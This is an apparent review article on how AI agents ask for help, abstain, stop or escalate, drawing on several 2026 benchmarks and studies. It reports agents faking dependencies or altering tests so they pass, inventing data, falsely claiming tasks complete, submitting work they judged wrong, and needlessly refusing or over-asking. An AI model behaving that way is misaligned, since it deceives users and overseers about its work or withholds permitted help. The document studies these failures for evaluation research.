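Escalation hands the task to another system, but warning the model and letting it continue takes fewer resources. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict whether an agent's run would fail. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The critic's AUROC was 0.94, although the test data came from only 21 tasks.

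On questions that required several searches, these interventions lowered the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64.0% to 38.5% or lower. Another agent, Qwen-3-8B, succeeded 57% of the time without intervention and 51% of the time when the system undid actions that the critic had flagged. This was hardly better than the agent's 49% success rate when the system undid random actions equally often.

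Interventions, like retries, can spoil attempts that would have succeeded, and the same break-even rule applies to the agent's failure rate. In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks, the interventions rescued about 12% of Qwen's failures and disrupted 56% of its successes, so they would help only if Qwen failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, so Vasudev and colleagues predicted a gain. Adding warnings raised its success rate on the full set of 202 tasks from 5.8% to 8.6%.

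Better prediction would have brought only limited gains. On the search questions, intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have gained 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the agent, while letting the agent finish two attempts and always choosing the better one would have gained 6.7 to 11.0. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to answer correctly. Undoing the action often made it abandon the right answer and begin an unnecessary search.

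## Whether agents ask for help and stop when they should

In Vasudev and colleagues' experiment, the interventions came from outside the agent. An agent can also decide to ask a question, or to stop and report that it can't finish. Most tests of these decisions put an obstacle in the agent's way, such as a missing instruction or a broken tool, because researchers then know the right response. An agent's own errors are harder for researchers to test and harder for the agent to notice. For example, an archive's website may mention that the parish register burned, but a wrong date for the chapel looks just like a right one.

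### Gaps that appear during the work

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks that strong agents can usually complete and had annotators remove or obscure some of the information. Half the tasks are changes to real software and half are SQL database queries. Each task contains three to five blockers, which are gaps that the agent can close only by asking. One SQL task is to find the number of "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Another is about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

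The annotators made sure that the answer appeared nowhere in the files and was not a common default that an experienced developer would guess. Each task also had to be nearly impossible without asking, so that reference models passed at most 5% of the time. The agent can ask a simulated colleague, played by Llama 3.3 70B, for help. If a question is about a blocker, the colleague supplies the missing detail. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question".

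An agent usually has to start work before it can find the blockers. On the SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of them when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with two measures and combine them:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{questions that target a blocker}}{\text{questions asked}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{blockers resolved}}{\text{blockers in the task}}$$

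$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, whereas a simple average of the two would be 44%.

In the table below, an agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
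|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQL** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
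| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The pass rates understate how well the agents notice gaps, because missing a single blocker is enough to fail a task. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each of a task's four blockers, independently of the others. It would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on 36% of tasks, which is close to Opus 4.6's 39.3% on SQL. Recall is a better measure of how often an agent notices that it needs to ask.

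Precision is also a strict measure, because the colleague rejects questions that are too broad and questions about gaps that the annotators did not record. A real colleague may have been glad to answer some of the 74% of Opus 4.6's software questions that counted as irrelevant.

Newer models do better on the software tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 15% of them. GPT-5.5 passed 32%, up from 1.3% for GPT-5.4, and resolved 55% of the blockers.

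### Recognising a problem and submitting anyway

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly failed by acting confidently on a wrong belief. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per SQL task, but each task contained about four blockers, so it could not have resolved most of them even if every question had been good.

Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise the problem more often. In one typical failure, it reasoned that the task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. Trinh and colleagues report that it had recognised it was stuck but submitted anyway in 45% of its "alignment" failures, in which an agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up. They conclude that detecting uncertainty and resolving it are separate skills.

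That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The 45% is 9 of 20 SQL runs in which Claude had no way to ask for help. When it could ask, the figure was 8 of 20, compared with 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 11 of 35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These samples are too small to show that Claude differs from the others, but all three models sometimes submitted work despite clear evidence that it was wrong, even when they could ask for help.

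### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of each task, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. They trained one version on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and tested them on 30 new tasks of each type.

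Recall, precision and the pass rate all rose. A version trained only on SQL also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it cannot resolve alone.

The trained model may also have learned that tasks of this sort always have something missing. In a task with four blockers, a question that finds a new one earns 0.55 points in total, so asking raises the expected score whenever the chance of finding one is above about 15%. The rise in precision is evidence that the model did more than ask more often. But every task in the benchmark contains blockers, so the results can't show whether the model would ask needless questions when a user's instructions are complete.

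### Tasks an agent should not carry out

A test of whether agents stop when they should needs both tasks they should finish and tasks they should not. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments such as travel booking and file management. Each pair has a version in which the agent should act and another in which a single change to the request, the tools or the environment means it should abstain, by refusing or asking for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

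| | Acts when it should | Abstains when it should | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The models were more accurate when the right choice was to act than when it was to abstain, by 21 points on average. Opus 4.7 was the only exception. Being good at a task did not make a model better at knowing when to abstain. Within each model, success on the version of a task that called for acting was almost unrelated to success on the paired version that called for abstaining.

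The models did best when the obstacle was the lack of a necessary tool (67% of pairs, on average) and worst when it was a conflict between two sources of evidence (28%). They were no more likely to refuse a task that risked damage by changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, than one that only asked for a report.

Some agents acted before noticing the problem. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In 74% of the failures where the problem emerged only during the work, the agent had received the relevant information from a tool but carried on. It may not have understood the information, so not all of these agents ignored a known problem.

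The failures also differ in how much harm they do. In 17.8% of the runs that called for abstaining, the agent held back from the critical action but never told the user why. In 2.6%, it took the action and then wrote as if it had refused.

### What it costs not to stop

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made tasks impossible by taking away tools. They had three strong models complete each task, then removed the tools that all three had used. Human reviewers checked a sample of 283 of the resulting 1,036 tasks and judged 94.7% of the sample to be impossible. The researchers prompted each agent to decide whether the task was feasible before starting, and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't.

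Even with this instruction, GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, the lowest rate of the nine models. Qwen3.5-9B had the highest rate, at 73.9%. Runs that continued until they failed used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as runs that stopped early, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 averaged 6,000 tokens when it continued and 1,300 when it stopped early. Some of that gap may come from the tasks, since a missing tool may be easier to spot when a task is short.

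Qwen3.5-122B wrongly continued on 57.8% of the tasks when it worked alone, but on 2.6% when it planned the work and GPT-OSS-120B carried it out. Cheng and colleagues suggest the rate fell because writing a plan forces the model to list the tools it will need. The lower rate is an improvement only if the pair still attempts the tasks it can do, since an agent that always stopped would never wrongly continue.

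### Retrying, correcting or giving up

Tool errors are the closest that tests of agents come to the distinction between errors that a retry can fix and errors that it can't. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, used three kinds:

- A transient error, such as a service that is briefly unavailable, calls for repeating the same request.
- A fixable error, such as an edit command with an empty field, calls for a corrected request.
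- An unrecoverable error, such as a refusal of access, calls for stopping and telling the user.

The first test covered six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The error message stayed in the tool's output, where agents normally find it. Five of the six models repeated the request after at most 37% of transient errors and corrected 2–80% of fixable errors.

In these failures, the models may have understood the errors but still chosen badly. Moving the message from the tool's output to a note in the user's turn improved the choices of five models, although the note gave no advice about what to do. But the change also made two models less likely to stop after an unrecoverable error.

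Whether a model stopped could depend almost entirely on the layout of the conversation. With the usual layout, Llama 3.3 70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors. It stopped only 2% of the time when Woo and colleagues deleted the failed request and added a note to the user's original message, explaining the error and advising the model to tell the user. When they kept the failed request and put the same note in a new user message, it stopped every time. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, even the instruction "Do not call any tool again" had no effect until they changed the layout.

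An agent that keeps trying may therefore have all the information it needs to stop. But most of the improved versions included a sentence on what to do next, so they mainly show how well models follow advice and are only weak evidence that a model can work out for itself which kind of error it faces.

Woo and colleagues also built a program that classifies errors and adds the advice in a new user message. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, the program raised the success rate after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones, even though it gave the right advice for only about 30% of those errors. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark.

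The effect was most striking in a small test with a coding agent, which had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without the program, Qwen3-8B reported the problem in 67% of runs, and in 33% it wrote a results file anyway, with data it must have invented. For Qwen3-32B, both figures were 50%. With the program, the models reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented no data.

### Inventing what is missing

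*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, studies the same problem in agents that set up software. Each project in the study needs a package that the agent has no legitimate way to obtain, for example because it is on a company's private server. The project's tests can pass only if the agent writes a fake package or changes the tests.

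SetupX, an existing setup agent running on Qwen3.5-Plus, faked a package in all 16 runs of one experiment that had no rule against doing so. Matter then added a rule to the prompt that forbade replacements and told the agent to report the failure instead. The agent still faked the package in 15 of 24 runs. In one of those 15, it repeated the rule in its reasoning, called the fake package "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround", and created it in the same step.

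Matter then built a simpler agent to test which measures would help. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended with a fabricated package or altered tests.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| The policy with a specific rule against replacements | 14 | 3 |
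| The policy with that rule, and the reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| A direct rule in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| A direct rule and a reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

Neither model used the reporting tool when it was the only measure. A direct rule stopped most of the fabrication, but in the 13 runs where Qwen obeyed the rule, it kept working until it reached the 60-step limit. When filing a report also ended the run, Qwen reported the failure in 15 of 16 runs.

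The same combination was not enough in Repo2Run, another existing agent. The tests still passed in all 16 runs when Matter only added the measures to the prompt, and in 13 of 16 after Matter changed how the agent called its tools. The fabrication stopped only when Matter also replaced the original prompt, which put more emphasis on passing the tests.

Matter counted every run with passing tests as cheating. That is too harsh on an agent that openly disclosed writing a temporary replacement, which a developer might find useful. The counts measure how often agents worked around the obstacle. If some of the final reports disclosed the replacement, the counts overstate how often agents hid what they had done.

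### Reporting whether the work is finished

A user who can't watch an agent work has to rely on its reports. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had agents handle simulated telephone customers and end each message with a label for the stage they had reached. A program worked out the true stage from the state of the simulated system.

In the middle of a task, two older models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1, labeled the current stage correctly only 6–12% of the time. Their wrong labels usually named a stage they had already passed. Three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were right 74–100% of the time. But after the task was complete, these three labeled it complete only 48–64% of the time, and every wrong label named an earlier stage. (GPT-6 Astra's labels were scored without penalizing a formatting fault that would have made them all invalid.) Some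 of this caution may be reasonable, since an agent can't always tell whether the customer considers the problem solved.

Agents can also claim that a task is complete when it isn't. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave nine systems a task that was left unfinished. When they withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the remaining step to another system, false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Some agents may have meant that their own part was complete, but a user who read "completed" would still have been misled.

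### Wrong beliefs of the agent's own

The results on obstacles are better evidence about how agents act on problems than about whether they notice their own errors. An agent that repeats a rule and then breaks it is unlikely to stop because of a faint doubt that appears nowhere in the text, so poor results on obstacles suggest that agents will also handle their own errors poorly. Good results are much less informative, because an agent can read an error message or see that a tool is missing, while a model that misremembers a date may have nothing to read that contradicts it.

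In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing an agent's own errors. They asked a model research questions without giving it tools, and kept the questions where it gave a wrong answer and then stood by it. They then gave those questions to an agent built on the same model, this time with a search tool. For instance, an assistant that insists the chapel dates from 1874 might find a parish newsletter that gives another year.

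Sun and colleagues measured three things. "Identify" is an F1 score for whether the agent recognised a conflict or gap while working, with other questions as a control. "Solve" is how often it then searched again and finished properly. "Escalate" is how often it acknowledged uncertainty in its final answer when that answer was wrong.

The coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90.0% on Identify for BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches. It answered 55% of the questions correctly. But it never acknowledged uncertainty in the roughly 52 answers it got wrong, so its Escalate score was 0. On MoNaCo, which requires combining facts from many documents, Claude Code acknowledged uncertainty in 13.9% of its wrong answers, and an agent built on GPT-5 in 1.6%.

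An agent that recognises a conflict early in a search may later wrongly believe that it has settled the matter, so this may not be a failure to report known problems. The scores are also approximate, because the language model that assigned them agreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 70% of the Identify cases and 72% of the Escalate cases the annotators checked.

Sun and colleagues added a short instruction to the prompt, asking the agents to consider other readings of the evidence and to name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, this raised the share of wrong answers in which the agent acknowledged uncertainty from 1.6% to 60.7% for the GPT-5 agent and from 13.9% to 60.8% for Claude Code. Accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2% for the GPT-5 agent and from 8.3% to 3.7% for Claude Code.

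The agents can write that they are unsure when asked to. The Escalate score doesn't measure whether they became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It covers only wrong answers, so an agent that added a warning to every answer would score 100%.

None of these experiments tests whether an agent matches its response to the kind of error it has made. Such a test would give an agent a mix of its own mistakes, some like the miscounted days and some like the misdated chapel, and check whether it recounts the days and asks someone about the chapel. The agents in Woo and colleagues' experiment did face errors that called for different responses, but each error came with a message describing what had gone wrong.

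### The case against frequent asking

Asking more often would fix many of the failures above, but it would take up the user's time. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.6 questions per SQL task, and nearly two-thirds were irrelevant. A user who gets many pointless questions may start answering without reading them, which wastes the useful ones too.

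In ordinary use, agents seem to stop mostly for reasons other than doubt about their own work. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?*, a software vendor's summary of research by Anthropic, lists the most common reasons Claude Code pauses to ask: to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information (21%) and to clarify a vague request (13%). People most often interrupt Claude Code to supply missing technical context (32%). Some of those interruptions may answer questions the agent should have asked.

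According to Darwin AI, Anthropic trains Claude to recognise its uncertainty and ask for help. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes more broadly how Anthropic wants its models to behave. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic writes that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. The experiments show that models still fall short of the behaviour developers aim for in such policies.

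Needless refusal has a cost as well, and a test with equal numbers of good and bad tasks can hide it. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same paired score in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. But suppose that only 50 of every 1,000 real requests are ones an agent should not carry out. At the benchmark's rates, Opus would mishandle about 7 fewer of those 50 than Gemini, and about 133 more of the other 950. Opus would be the better choice only if wrongly going ahead cost about 20 times as much as failing an ordinary request. (Not all of its failures on ordinary requests were refusals, since an agent can also attempt a task and not complete it.)

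Getting an agent to stop more often doesn't have to make it give up on tasks it can do. Matter included a project that the agents could set up properly with a script described in its documentation. The simpler agent succeeded on it in all eight runs under every combination of rules and reporting tools, and never reported a problem that wasn't there. But that project was easy, and an agent is more likely to stop needlessly when a task is possible but difficult.
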